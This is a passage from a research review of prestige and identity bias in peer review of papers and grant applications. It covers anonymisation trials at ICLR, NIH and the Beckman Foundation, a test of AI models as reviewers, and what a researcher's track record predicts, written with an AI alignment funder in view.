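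The odds of a positive review were 1.63 times as high for papers with a famous author, 1.58 times as high for those from a top university, and 2.10 times as high for those from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. If a paper would otherwise have had a 30% chance of a positive review, a famous author would raise that chance to about 41%, and an affiliation with one of the four companies would raise it to about 47%.

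The name itself probably has a smaller effect than these figures suggest. Reviewers bid for the papers they wanted to review, and those who could see names bid for fewer (19.9 on average, against 24.9) and favoured top institutions. A famous author's paper was therefore more likely to reach a reviewer who already liked that author's work. The correction for quality is also incomplete. The scores of two reviewers who couldn't see the names had a correlation of only 0.38, so their average is a rough measure of quality. If famous authors do write better papers, part of the estimated effect of fame will be due to the quality of their papers.

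Uchida (2025), in *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*, avoided the problem of bidding by randomly assigning submissions to reviewers at Cosyne, a computational neuroscience conference. Each of 657 submissions went to two reviewers who saw the authors' names and two who didn't. The 245 reviewers read only a 300-word abstract and a two-page summary, not a full paper.

Reviewers who saw the names scored students' submissions about a quarter of a standard deviation below those of more senior applicants. Among reviewers who didn't see the names, that gap was more than 60% smaller, and the gap between applicants from the top 20 institutions and everyone else was about 30% smaller. Uchida found no clear change by gender.

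A similar trial, *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* by Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues, had partly opposite results. It compared the two systems on 530 submissions to another academic conference. Showing authors' names helped submissions with senior co-authors, but it also helped first authors who were still PhD students and hurt Asian first authors compared with white ones. Only 40% of the top-rated submissions were the same under both systems, partly because reviewers disagree so much anyway.

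Experiments that changed only the institution or country have found less bias. Largent and Snodgrass describe one from 1978, in which 68 volunteers reviewed manuscripts that supposedly came from either a prestigious university or a little-known college. The institution had no significant effect on their ratings. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* (Nielsen, Baker and colleagues, 2021) describes a much larger experiment, in which 4,147 scientists in six disciplines rated abstracts with varied universities and countries. It found only weak evidence of bias. Reviewers may therefore be influenced more by a famous author than by a famous institution, though the result for companies at the web search conference doesn't fit that pattern.

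### Two studies of ICLR

The most recent evidence concerns ICLR, the machine learning conference that Huang studied. ICLR hides authors' names from reviewers, but authors may post their papers on the preprint site arXiv before review starts, so a reviewer can find the names with a quick search. In November 2025, a bug in OpenReview, the system that ICLR and other conferences use, exposed the identities of authors and reviewers, and some people called for fully open review. In *Who Pays for Open Review?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked who would gain from fully open review.

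They analysed over 18,000 submissions to ICLR 2026. A paper counted as open if its preprint appeared before review began in October 2025, and as blind if no preprint had appeared by the time decisions were released in January. They left out papers first posted in between. Of the 13,726 papers that received a decision, 5,189 were open and 6,700 were blind.

Their model starts from the possibility that authors with better reputations write better papers. Let π be an author's reputation, π̄ the average reputation, and q(π) the average quality of papers by authors with reputation π. A blind reviewer can't see π and treats everyone as average. The expected scores are then

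blind: q(π) + γπ̄

open: q(π) + γπ

and the gain from being visible is the difference between them, γ(π − π̄).

Quality cancels out, which leaves γ, the points reviewers add for each unit of reputation they can see. The gain is positive for authors with above-average reputations and negative for those with below-average ones, so showing names shifts points from little-known authors to well-known ones. To estimate γ, Zhao and colleagues measured how steeply scores rose with reputation in each group, then subtracted the slope under blind review from the slope under open review. Their main measure of reputation sorted institutions into ten tiers. The slopes below are in points per tier, on ICLR's scale from 0 to 10.

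| Whose institution counts | Blind slope | Open slope | γ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.007 | 0.31 |
| Author at the highest-ranked institution | 0.057 | 0.072 | 0.015 | 0.04 |
| Average of all authors | 0.050 | 0.071 | 0.021 | 0.008 |

Even the largest γ adds up to only 0.19 points between the bottom tier and the top. On the same measure, the blind slope is 70% of the open one. Most of the advantage of authors at leading institutions therefore seems to come from their papers rather than their visible names.

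The difference matters most near the acceptance line. Among open papers, when the best-placed author was one tier higher, the chance of reaching an average score of 2 was 0.2 percentage points higher, the chance of reaching 4.5 was 2.5 points higher, and the chance of reaching 7 was 0.3 points higher. Most papers get middling scores, so even the same small bonus for every well-known author would carry many more papers past 4.5 than past 7. The pattern therefore needn't mean that undecided reviewers rely more on names.

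Comparing papers with and without preprints is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because authors choose whether to post one. Those who posted early came from higher-ranked universities, with an average world rank of 343, against 427 for the others. They may also have posted the papers they were proudest of, or improved them after early comments. If leading groups do either more than others, the open slope will be steeper even if no reviewer looks up a name.

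For this reason Zhao and colleagues call their estimate an upper bound, but some errors would make the measured difference too small. Many reviewers of open papers probably never searched for the authors, and the bug may have revealed who wrote some blind papers before the scores were final.

Another result fits poorly with Zhao and colleagues' conclusion. They cite an earlier analysis of five years of ICLR, which found that posting a preprint early had only a small effect on acceptance and helped well-known and little-known authors about equally. They take this as support for using preprints to split the papers. But if reviewers reward a visible reputation, early posting should help well-known authors more.

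Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Association between author metadata and acceptance*, studied the decisions area chairs make after reading the reviews, and found no advantage for leading institutions at ICLR between 2017 and 2022. They paired 1,585 borderline papers from the top 30% of institutions with papers from other institutions that had nearly identical scores, similar topics, and the same or a nearby year. Area chairs accepted 51.2% of the papers from leading institutions and 53.7% of the others. The odds ratio was 0.82, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.67 to 1.00, so leading institutions did slightly worse, if anything.

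This doesn't contradict the later study, because pairing papers by score removes any bias already in the scores. Suppose reviewers had guessed who the authors were and scored papers from leading institutions slightly higher. Those papers would be a little weaker than the equally scored papers in the other group, and an area chair who judged purely on quality would accept fewer of them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot detect bias among the reviewers.

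### AI reviewers and a sentence about the author

Zhao and colleagues also tested AI models, which let them change only the author and keep the paper fixed. They gave 600 of the submissions to five models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each model scored every paper four times, once with no author line and once with each of three lines describing the author as little established, mid-career, or senior and well known with over 100,000 citations.

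For four of the five models, all but GPT-5.6 Sol, the average score rose by 0.2 to 0.6 points from the lowest author reputation to the highest. The rise was 0.5 points for Claude Opus 5. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the paper reports average gaps of both 0.32 and 0.18 for what appears to be the same set-up.

Since only the description changed, it almost certainly caused the rise. Zhao and colleagues treat this as support for their findings about human reviewers, but the support is weak. The models were told the author's reputation, whereas ICLR's reviewers had to search for a name, and a bias in a language model doesn't prove that a particular group of people has the same bias.

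The experiment is more useful to a funder considering screening proposals with AI. One unsupported sentence about the applicant raised the score that most of these models gave. Famous names did not mislead the system that Wen and colleagues trained, so training may help. A simpler fix is to delete the name and any description of the applicant before the model reads the proposal.

### Attention, inference and halo

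Whether a funder should worry about these effects depends on what causes them. Reviewers may give more attention to people they have heard of. They may reasonably infer that someone whose earlier work was careful has probably been careful again. Or their good impression of a person may influence unrelated judgements about the work, which is known as a halo effect.

A famous author's name clearly makes reviewers more willing to take on a paper. When the invitation named Smith, 38.5% of the researchers who replied to Huber and colleagues agreed to review the paper, compared with 28.5% when it named Inoua. The bids at the web search conference followed the same pattern. There is less evidence that the name changes how closely reviewers read the paper once they have it. Okike's two groups found the same number of planted errors, which suggests that they read about equally closely but drew different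 conclusions.

If reviewers were making sensible inferences from authors' names, scores given with names should predict later results better than scores given without them. Uchida followed the submissions for five years and found that scores given without names predicted citations and publication just as well. The papers that would have been accepted with and without names were also of similar quality, and Uchida could rule out an average difference of more than five citations. Reviewers who saw names did no better even though any extra citations that fame attracts would have favoured them. Pleskac and colleagues also found that both kinds of score predicted eventual publication about equally well.

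Reviewers may still have learned something useful from the names but made mistakes that cancelled it out. To find out, Uchida ran a second experiment in which reviewers also predicted each submission's citations, publication and talk quality. They were too pessimistic about students' papers and expected students to give worse talks. These two beliefs explained the whole gap between students and senior applicants.

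The other causes that the experiment accounted for did not explain the gap between institutions. Uchida considers the gap consistent with a plain preference for top-ranked institutions, or with hostility toward the others. This is plausible, but Uchida infers it from what remained after accounting for those causes, and the remainder includes the effects of anything the experiment failed to measure.

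The best evidence for a halo effect is that Smith's name raised the ratings of all six aspects of the paper that Huber and colleagues asked about, including its organisation and whether the figures and tables were appropriate. A distinguished career may be a good reason to trust data that a reviewer can't check, but reviewers could judge the organisation and figures for themselves. The higher ratings for methods in Okike's experiment are similar evidence, since every reviewer could read the same methods, with the same errors.

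### From papers to proposals

A reviewer can check much of the work in a finished paper, but has to guess whether the team behind a proposal will run the experiments properly, notice when something goes wrong, and finish. The team's past work is evidence about all of that, so an author's name can be more informative on a proposal than on a paper. If Smith's name had cut rejections of a grant application by 26 points, some of that change might have been correct.

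But a proposal also gives a reviewer fewer facts that could correct a mistaken impression. Take proposal A from the first section, which was 6% feasible (0.2 for the method × 0.6 for the team × 0.5 for the timing). Suppose the reviewer learns that the applicant has finished several similar projects, and raises the 0.6 to 0.9. That raises feasibility to 9%, which may be right. But if the reviewer is so impressed that they also raise the method's chance from 0.2 to 0.3, without learning anything new about the method, feasibility rises to 13.5%. The increase from 9% to 13.5% is prestige bias, and a single overall score would hide it.

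The risk is greatest for ambitious proposals, where most of the uncertainty is about the method. A reviewer who can't follow the mathematics may find it much easier to ask whether the applicant tends to be right.

Uchida's experiment is the closest of these to a grant round, because reviewers saw only short summaries, not much longer than the Alignment Project's first form. Uchida's *What hiding applicant names reveals about discrimination in evaluations* (CEPR, 2025) lists grant allocation among the decisions that may face the same trade-off between fairness and quality. Seeing names didn't help reviewers in the experiment pick better work. However, the summaries described research that was already under way, often with results, so reviewers had much less need to predict whether the team could do it. Finding out whether names help with that prediction takes evidence from grants, including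 trials with anonymised applications and records of what applicants went on to produce.

A small bias can matter a great deal when a funder rejects most applicants. In Uchida's data, the score gap between students and senior applicants was about 0.15 standard deviations smaller without names. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution and a funder shortlists one applicant in eight, as the Alignment Project did. A bonus of 0.15 standard deviations would raise an applicant's chance of being shortlisted from the average 12.5% to about 16%. The funder would hardly notice the bonus in the scores, but over several rounds it would noticeably change who gets money.

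None of these experiments tested how reviewers score authors they know personally. Huber and colleagues thought that few of their reviewers had met Smith, so they were measuring the effect of fame on strangers. A reviewer who has worked with an applicant, as often happens in AI safety, may know things about the applicant's reliability that a list of papers doesn't show, but may also find it hard to give a friend a low score. The experiments don't show which effect is larger.

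## What changes when grant applications are anonymised

*An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* (Nakamura et al., 2021) reports the results of a large experiment on anonymising real grant applications to NIH, the American medical research funder. An advisory group had recommended such a test after a 2011 study found that Black scientists were 55% as likely as White scientists to win NIH research funding.

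### The NIH redaction experiment

The experiment used 1,200 applications that NIH had reviewed in 2014 and 2015 for the R01, its main grant for research projects. Black scientists led 400 of them, nearly 80% of all R01 applications led by Black scientists in those years. Another 400 came from White scientists and matched the first group on original scores and seven other features, including career stage and how much NIH money the institution received. The last 400 were a random sample of applications from White scientists.

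A contractor's team of 25 removed names, institutions and other identifying details. This took two to eight hours per application, plus two to four hours of checking, or between 4,800 and 14,400 hours in total. Nakamura and colleagues concluded that NIH could not do this for every application it receives. A language model could now do a first pass in minutes, so the time required is a weaker objection than it was in 2021.

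The reviewers were 2,116 scientists with experience of NIH panels. Three read each application in its original form and three others read the redacted version. They scored it from 1 (best) to 9 (worst), wrote a critique, and then guessed who the applicant was. They did not meet as a panel to discuss the applications. The organisers told reviewers that the study concerned anonymisation, but did not mention the applicants' race.

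Redaction only partly hid applicants' identities. Reviewers of redacted applications usually didn't guess who the applicant was, but in 21% of cases they correctly named the applicant or the research group. Redaction reduced the share of Black applicants whom reviewers identified as Black from 58% to 28%. Reviewers of redacted applications got the applicant's race right about 70% of the time, only slightly more often than if they had always guessed "White" (67%).

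With names showing, the matched White applicants' scores averaged 3.9 and the Black applicants' 4.1, a gap of 0.20 standard deviations. Redaction cut the gap to about 0.10, almost entirely because White applicants' scores got worse, by 0.16 points on average. Black applicants' scores hardly moved (0.04 points worse). Black applicants could still have gained from redaction in a real round, because a funder with a fixed budget ranks applications against each other.

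The statistical support for this result is modest. In the preregistered main test, the effect of redaction did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.17). It did differ significantly in a second analysis that used the random sample of White applicants, but the researchers had not preregistered that analysis. The experiment had a 70% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, and the observed difference was about half that, so it could easily have missed a real effect of this size. Nakamura and colleagues put more weight on the similar pattern in both samples than on the p-values. That is reasonable, but the halving is an estimate that another experiment might not reproduce.

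The gap of 0.20 doesn't measure racial bias either. The two matched groups had received equal scores the first time, but White applicants as a whole had scored better than Black applicants. To find White applicants with equally poor scores, the researchers probably picked some whose first reviewers had been unusually harsh. New reviewers would then have scored those applicants closer to what they deserved, creating a gap between the groups.

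For any one applicant, redaction mattered much less than the choice of reviewers. Between the two versions, score changes for the middle half of applications ranged from 0.67 points better to 1 point worse, with a similar spread for Black and White applicants. Most of this variation must come from different reviewers reading the same science.

### Halo effects or missing context

Nakamura and colleagues offer two explanations for why White applicants scored worse when their applications were redacted. One is that a halo effect had raised their original scores, since White scientists are more likely to have the senior positions and connections that impress reviewers. If so, the redacted scores are fairer.

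The other explanation is that these applicants wrote their applications expecting reviewers to know who they were. A leading expert in a technique might have left out the details of how to use it, trusting that their name would reassure reviewers. Without the name, the missing details look like a flaw in the plan. This would hurt established scientists most, and they are disproportionately White.

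If redaction removed a halo effect, anonymised review should keep reducing the advantage of well-known applicants for as long as a funder uses it. If it removed context, applicants will learn to write the details out, and this reduction will fade after a round or two. About 28% of the reviewers of redacted applications disagreed that anonymous applications allow a fair and thorough review, which suggests that many of them felt something was missing.

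Reviewers who guessed that an applicant came from an institution with little NIH funding gave worse scores, even after the analysis adjusted for the applicant's actual institution. This fits the halo explanation, but reviewers made their guesses after scoring, so those who had read a weak application may have concluded from its quality that it came from a minor university. To separate the two explanations, a funder has to let applicants write for anonymised review from the start.

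### The Beckman Foundation's first round

The Arnold and Mabel Beckman Foundation, which gives awards to chemists and life scientists in their first four years on the tenure track at American institutions, has anonymised the letters of intent that applicants send first since 2020. Reviewers of these letters used to see a three-page proposal, a short CV and a list of the applicant's other funding. Now they see only a four-page proposal, from which applicants must leave out their name, gender and institution. The foundation then invites about 100 applicants a year to submit a full application, which still identifies the applicant and includes letters of recommendation.

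Hultgren and colleagues (2024), in *Blinding reduces institutional prestige bias during initial review of applications*, compared the four award years before the change with the four after it. They divided institutions into groups by prestige and calculated, for each group,

relative advantage = share of the group's applicants who succeed / share of all applicants who succeed.

A value of 1 means that applicants from that group do as well as the average applicant. No ranking of universities is definitive, so they used eight. They also made a combined list by averaging the ranks of the 96 institutions that appeared on at least five of the eight. The table shows the results for the combined list.

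| Rank of institution | Invited, names shown | Invited, names hidden | Won award, names shown throughout | Won award, names hidden in first round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 11–25 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 26–50 | 0.85 | 1.0 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 51–96 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| All others | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.83 |

Under the new policy, the top 25 institutions' share of awards fell from 75% to 45%. Applicants from institutions ranked 51 to 96 also did slightly worse.

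Dividing the award figures by the invitation figures isolates the later rounds, where reviewers knew the names under both policies. Among invited applicants, those from the top ten institutions were about 1.5 times as likely as the average to win an award, both before and after the change. For institutions ranked 11 to 25, this ratio fell from about 1.5 to 1.2. Hiding names in the first round therefore changed who reached the later rounds, but did little to reduce the advantage of top-ten applicants in those rounds.

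When *eLife* reviewed the paper, the referees objected that the link between prestige and success might have lost statistical significance only because there were fewer anonymous applications to analyse. Hultgren and colleagues added another year of data and replied that removing applications at random doesn't change the relative advantage. That is true on average, but a ratio calculated from fewer cases is less certain. Comparing the two periods directly answers the objection better. The foundation makes about ten awards a year, and three years of anonymous awards were available, so the top 25 institutions won roughly 30 of 40 awards before the change and 13 or 14 of 30 after it. A drop that large would happen by chance only about one or two times in a hundred.

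It is less certain that anonymity caused the drop. The foundation appoints new reviewers every year, the pandemic reduced the number of applications, proposals became a page longer, and reviewers knew the foundation was looking for prestige bias. If the mix of applicants had stayed the same, the fall in relative advantage would have lowered the top 25's share of awards to about 53%, so part of the drop to 45% may be due to changes in who applied.

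The change may not all be a reduction in bias, because the new policy hid applicants' CVs as well as their institutions, and reviewers may have had good reasons to prefer strong CVs. To find out how much of the advantage was prestige bias, the foundation would have to compare what the two groups of winners went on to achieve, but the study ends with the awards.

The policy was at least easy to carry out. Most applicants followed the instructions, and panels voted out only four letters for breaking them. According to the foundation, reviewers found the anonymous proposals easier to read and their meetings became shorter. That fits the European Southern Observatory's *Dual-Anonymous Guidelines for proposal preparation and submission*, which report that when members of panels allocating telescope time knew who had applied, about half of their discussions mentioned the team.

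### The same reviewer, before and after seeing the name

The Beckman comparison involved different reviewers and different proposals in each period. *Blinding applicants in a first-stage peer-review process of biomedical research grants* (Solans-Domènech, Guillamón and colleagues, 2017) avoided both problems by having the same reviewers assess each proposal without knowing who had written it, then again after learning the names. Reviewers changed 18.5% of their 5,002 assessments, raising the assessment in 11.9% of cases and lowering it in 6.6%. The share of assessments changed ranged from 10.5% to 27.7% depending on the year.

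The score changes were associated with a favourable view of the lead researcher's or team's experience. Solans-Domènech and colleagues take this as a reason to hide identities, because anonymity helps reviewers concentrate on the proposal. But a reviewer who raises a score because the team has done this kind of work before may simply be correcting an estimate of execution risk. The figures do not show whether the second scores were more accurate. They may also understate the influence of names, because people are often reluctant to change a score they have just given.

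Simsek, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2024), in *Do grant proposal texts matter for funding decisions*, tested the reverse of anonymisation by withholding the full proposal instead of the applicant's identity. They worked with the Dutch Research Council on a competition for early-career awards of €800,000. A random half of the panel members saw each applicant's CV and full proposal, while the others saw the CV and a one-paragraph summary. Withholding the full text made no detectable difference to how panel members ranked the applicants.

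One explanation is that panel members had largely made up their minds from the CV. If that is common, anonymising applications would force reviewers to rely on text that currently has little influence on their decisions. But panel members may have learned most of what they needed to know about the idea from the summary, and reviewers disagree so much that a moderate effect of the full text could be hard to detect.

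A trial now under way should help to distinguish between these possibilities. In *Bias in Peer Review*, Levine, Stein and Williams (2022) registered a plan to randomly assign a grantmaker's reviewers to see the project and the applicant, the project alone, or the applicant alone. The 100 applications in 2022 were enough for 400 reviews with full information, 200 of the project alone and 200 of the applicant alone. If reviewers who see only the applicant score applications about the same as those who see everything, the proposals have little influence on the scores. The trial is due to run until the end of 2027.

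### Two pages without a name

Of these trials, the "Big Pitch" run by the US National Science Foundation (NSF) most resembles the first stage of an alignment fund, because one of its panels read only a short statement of each idea. NSF asked biology applicants to add a two-page anonymous summary to their usual 15-page proposal. One panel rated the full proposals and another rated the summaries, and they chose largely different projects. *NSF's 'Big Pitch' Tests Anonymized Grant Reviews* (2012), a news report in *Science*, suggested that NSF might be turning down deserving proposals because of bias.

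The trial could not show that. As the physicist Ted Bunn complained in *Does NSF know how to design an experiment*, it removed both the names and 13 pages of each proposal, so nobody can tell which change made the panels disagree. Yarkoni (2012) added in *Big Pitch or Big Lottery* that the second panel may have been choosing more or less at random, if two pages are too few to tell a very good proposal from a fairly good one. He suggested that NSF should have had two panels read the summaries to see whether they agreed with each other.

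Even two panels reading the same full proposals would have chosen many different projects, as the NeurIPS committees did with papers. The trial led to only about 25 awards, too few to show which panel chose better.

One winner's case shows how a thin publication record can count against both an applicant's ability to do the work and the method she proposes. Shirley Taylor, a microbiologist at Virginia Commonwealth University, had failed twice to get NIH money for a study of an enzyme that modifies mitochondrial DNA. Because she had published little, reviewers had questioned whether her preliminary results were valid. The panel that reviewed anonymised applications funded her. A fault in her data would have been a fair reason to doubt the method, but the first reviewers had inferred one from the length of her publication list, which is mostly evidence about whether she could carry out the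 study.

### Names without a reputation

Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) reported the best-known null result on names in grant review in *Little race or gender bias in an experiment of initial review*. They took 48 real R01 applications, half of which NIH had funded, and replaced the lead applicant's name with an invented one that suggested a White man, a White woman, a Black man or a Black woman. They paid 412 scientists $300 each to review three applications, two that appeared to come from White men and one that appeared to come from one of the other groups.

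The invented names made no detectable difference to the scores. Forscher and colleagues ruled out an average advantage for White men of half a point or more on NIH's nine-point scale. They reran the analysis in 4,536 reasonable ways, and 99.7% of the estimates showed no significant bias in favour of White or male applicants.

This is consistent with the NIH redaction experiment, where the gap between White and Black applicants was about 0.2 points, well below half a point. More importantly, Forscher's experiment changed the race and gender that a name suggested, while redaction removed everything that identified the applicant, including reputation and institution.

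For the same reason, the experiment does not test how prestige affects reviewers. Every lead applicant was fictitious, so no reviewer could have known them, their earlier work or their reputation. The researchers also tried to avoid giving reviewers applications written by scientists the reviewers knew. An experiment on prestige would have to compare a famous name with an unknown one, as Huber's team did with Vernon Smith's paper. Forscher and colleagues warn that reviewers may still favour famous scientists and prestigious institutions.

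Hiding names doesn't always close gaps between groups either. Kolev, Fuentes-Medel and Murray studied proposals to the Gates Foundation from 2008 to 2017 in *Is Blinded Review Enough*. Women scored significantly lower than men even though reviewers could not see who had applied, and neither the proposals' topics nor the reviewers' characteristics explained the difference. If reviewers didn't guess the applicants' gender, something in the proposals must have produced the gap. By contrast, *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, a review of the wider literature, found that women usually succeed about as often as men, except where reviewers focus on the quality of the researcher instead of the proposal. Anonymity can remove a bias that depends on knowing who applied, but it cannot correct for what reviewers reward in the writing.

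### How reviewers recognise anonymous applicants

The 21% of cases in which NIH reviewers named the applicant came after hours of careful redaction, in a field with tens of thousands of applicants. If three reviewers each had a 21% chance of recognising an applicant, and did so independently, the chance that at least one would know is

1 − 0.79³ ≈ 0.51.

In a panel discussion, that reviewer can tell the others, or merely sound unusually confident about the team.

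Citations are the most obvious clue to an applicant's identity. An applicant who writes "we showed earlier" and cites a paper reveals who they are, which is why the Beckman Foundation prescribes a format for references. But a reviewer can also notice that five of the twenty references are to one little-known group. Leaving those references out may remove the best evidence that the method works. Unpublished data, special equipment or unusual software can also identify an applicant.

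Some research agendas are so closely tied to particular people that no amount of editing will stop reviewers from guessing who wrote the proposal. A proposal to study neural networks with singular learning theory will make many alignment reviewers think of Timaeus, and one on debate will make them think of Geoffrey Irving. Anyone can take up these ideas, so the guess may be wrong. A wrong guess can bias the review as much as a right one, because the proposal may benefit from someone else's reputation or suffer from a reviewer's old quarrel with that person. When only a few dozen people work on a problem and the reviewers are among them, they may already have heard the applicant describe the project.

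Public drafts can also reveal who wrote a proposal, a problem the ICLR studies faced because some authors post papers before review. Grant reviewers look things up too. In Forscher's experiment, 139 of the 446 recruits admitted to searching a medical database or looking up a paper, although the researchers had told them not to use outside sources. The researchers excluded 34 of them who had either discovered that a named person was fictitious or looked up a paper from the applicant's CV.

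Alignment funders should expect reviewers to recognise anonymised applicants far more often than NIH found. Researchers often publish an idea on LessWrong months before they apply for funding, and the likely reviewers read the same forum. A reviewer who has argued with the applicant in the comments will recognise the idea without searching for it. Forbidding applicants to publish first would do more harm than good, because public criticism improves proposals, and researchers without a degree or a well-known employer may have no track record other than a series of good posts.

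Reviewers are most likely to recognise applicants whose work they already know and whose ideas have attracted attention. Imperfect anonymisation could therefore preserve much of the advantage of established researchers, while unknown applicants get no credit for solid but obscure work. In the NIH experiment, excluding the reviews in which the reviewer had correctly named the applicant hardly changed the results, so recognition may have done little harm there. It could matter more in a smaller field, where reviewers recognise applicants more often.

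A funder can easily check how often reviewers recognise anonymised applicants by asking them, after they submit their scores, to name the applicant and say how sure they are. If they are right one time in five, hiding names is probably worth the trouble even though it sometimes fails, but if they are right most of the time, the funder is going to that trouble for few of the benefits.

### Judging a plan without knowing the team

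Even perfect anonymity makes execution risk harder to judge, because reviewers cannot see who is on the team. A realistic budget and a sensible order of work suggest that the applicants know what they are doing, but they don't show whether the applicants have ever trained a model of the size they propose, or finished anything on time. A commenter on Yarkoni's post had recently sat on a panel that read four-page proposals, and its members felt they could fund the best few without seeing more. The commenter wrote that part of their confidence came from knowing that the applicants "could clearly complete the work".

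The proposal's text is also weaker evidence than it was in 2012, because AI can now write proposals without reviewers noticing, as happened at the Anthropic fellowship. When names are removed, an applicant with a language model and no relevant experience can look much like one who has worked on the problem for years.

Suppose a funder can back only one of two proposals. Proposal D has a 0.3 chance that its method can work and a team with a 0.4 chance of carrying it out. Proposal E has a weaker method (0.2) and a much stronger team (0.9). If each has a 0.5 chance of producing results in time, D is 6% feasible and E is 9% feasible. Reviewers who see no names will prefer D because its method is better, so the funder will back the less feasible project.

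If E's method had only a 0.1 chance of working, E's feasibility would fall to 4.5% and D would be the better choice. But if reviewers were so impressed by E's team that they put that chance at 0.15, they would estimate E's feasibility at 6.75% and choose E. In this case, hiding the names would lead to the right decision.

Which mistake does more harm depends partly on how much the teams differ. All the Beckman applicants had recently won tenure-track jobs, so hiring committees had already screened out most of the people who couldn't run a laboratory. Hiding their CVs therefore removed relatively little information about feasibility. An alignment fund with an open call may receive applications from a professor with a large group, an undergraduate and a mathematician who has never trained a neural network. If their chances of carrying out the same plan range from 0.1 to 0.9, anonymity hides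 a ninefold difference in feasibility.

The effect of anonymising also depends on the kind of grant. A reviewer can assess the method of a four-month experiment from two anonymous pages, and a failure would cost the funder little. A funder that backs a new institute is largely trusting particular people to hire, manage and choose problems for years. If Coefficient Giving had reviewed Resolution's plans without the founders' names, it could not have assessed much of what it was being asked to fund.

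## What an applicant's record predicts

The better past work predicts future work, the more reviewers lose when a funder hides an applicant's record. Past work is predictive to some extent, since some researchers' papers consistently attract more citations than others'. But citations vary far more among one researcher's papers than between researchers, and early luck can shape a career for years.

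### Stable differences and random timing

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, followed 2,887 physicists who had each published for at least 20 years. They counted the citations each paper received in its first ten years and found that a physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel prize for his first paper, and John Fenn won one for work he did after Yale had forced him to retire. The papers just before and after the most-cited one received no more citations than usual. A reviewer therefore shouldn't take a recent highly cited paper as a sign that the applicant's next one will also be better than usual, or assume that someone with fifteen ordinary papers won't write an exceptional one.

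If every scientist were drawing from the same lottery, a record would show only how many tickets each had bought. Sinatra and colleagues tested that idea and rejected it, because scientists with equally many papers differed too much in how often others cited them. A different model fitted the data much better:

c = Q × p

Here c is the number of citations a paper receives in ten years, Q is a constant for each scientist, and p is the paper's luck, which comes from the same distribution for everyone. For 95% of physicists with at least 50 papers, Q in the first half of their career matched Q in the second half, within the variation expected by chance.

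Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the variance of log citations splits into 0.21 from Q and 0.93 from p. Q's share is 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.93), or about 0.18. The formula for averaging reviewers' scores also gives the reliability of a record, with papers in place of reviewers and this share in place of r.

| Papers in the record | Reliability as a measure of Q | Correlation with the next paper's log citations |
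|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.43 |

Even a reviewer who knew a scientist's Q exactly could explain less than a fifth of the variation in how well the scientist's next paper does. If one scientist's Q is a standard deviation above average and another's is average, the first scientist's next paper will beat the second's only about 63% of the time.

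The record matters more for predicting rare successes. In the same model, any given paper by an average scientist has about a 0.5% chance of being among the top 1% for citations. For the scientist one standard deviation above average, the chance is about 1.8%, more than three times as high. This is a reason to consider records when judging ambitious proposals, though a funder can only estimate Q from however many papers the applicant has.

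It is less clear what Q measures. Sinatra and colleagues call it a scientist's ability to make the most of a project, but they couldn't explain why it differs between people, and they note that education, the current institution and the size of the field might all affect it. An applicant whose Q came partly from working in a well-run laboratory with good students may lose that part when they leave to start an institute. The data also exclude people who quit science early, and they measure citations, not whether a project reached its stated result.

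The model doesn't settle whether a record bears on method risk, because citation counts alone can't show whether some scientists are better at choosing problems. Sinatra and colleagues found no correlation between a project's potential, p, and a scientist's ability, Q, and concluded that scientists pick projects of random potential. If so, nobody is reliably good at choosing problems, and a record can't help a reviewer judge whether a new method will work. But the data contain only the product of Q and p. A scientist who always chose problems with twice the usual potential would have twice the citations on every paper, and this would appear in the model as a higher Q. Q could therefore include a talent for choosing problems.

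### Funding people instead of projects

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) selects accomplished biomedical scientists and supports them for years, with freedom to change direction and some tolerance of early failure. NIH grants have shorter review cycles and deliverables that the applicant sets out in advance. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared HHMI investigators with similarly accomplished scientists funded by NIH. The HHMI investigators produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate, and their research moved in newer directions.

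The comparison was between people with similar records, so their records can't explain the difference, and the result doesn't show that choosing people by their record works. If the result is causal, it suggests that good scientists do more original work when a funder gives them time and doesn't punish the first failure. It gives no evidence that the same funding terms would help someone with a weak record or none.

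It may not be entirely causal either, because HHMI didn't choose its investigators at random. The researchers gave more weight to NIH scientists who resembled the HHMI investigators, and compared how each group's output changed over time. These methods can adjust for measured differences and stable unmeasured ones, but not fully for something the selectors noticed that wasn't in the data, such as an unpublished result that was about to make someone famous.

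### Luck that ends up on a CV

Alternatively, scientists may have cited the HHMI investigators more because HHMI had chosen them. The sociologist Robert Merton used the term "Matthew effect" for the tendency of well-known scientists to get more attention than others for equivalent work. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang tested for this effect in *Matthew: Effect or Fable?* by comparing papers the investigators had published before HHMI appointed them with similar papers by other scientists. The appointment couldn't have improved the investigators' earlier papers, so any extra citations must have come from their new standing.

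The papers gained only a few citations, and only for a short time, so prestige probably explains little of HHMI's apparent success. The test may understate the effect of prestige, because readers had already had a chance to form an opinion of the old papers and might rely more on the author's name with a new one.

The gain was significantly larger where readers had more reason to be unsure of the paper's quality, or where the winner was relatively unknown. According to MIT News' *How the Matthew effect helps some scientific papers gain popularity*, the biggest gains went to papers in new research areas and lower-profile journals. Alignment research is a new area, and much of it never appears in a journal. If the pattern carries over, a fellowship or large grant will raise the reputation of alignment researchers' existing work more than it would in an established science, without improving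 that work.

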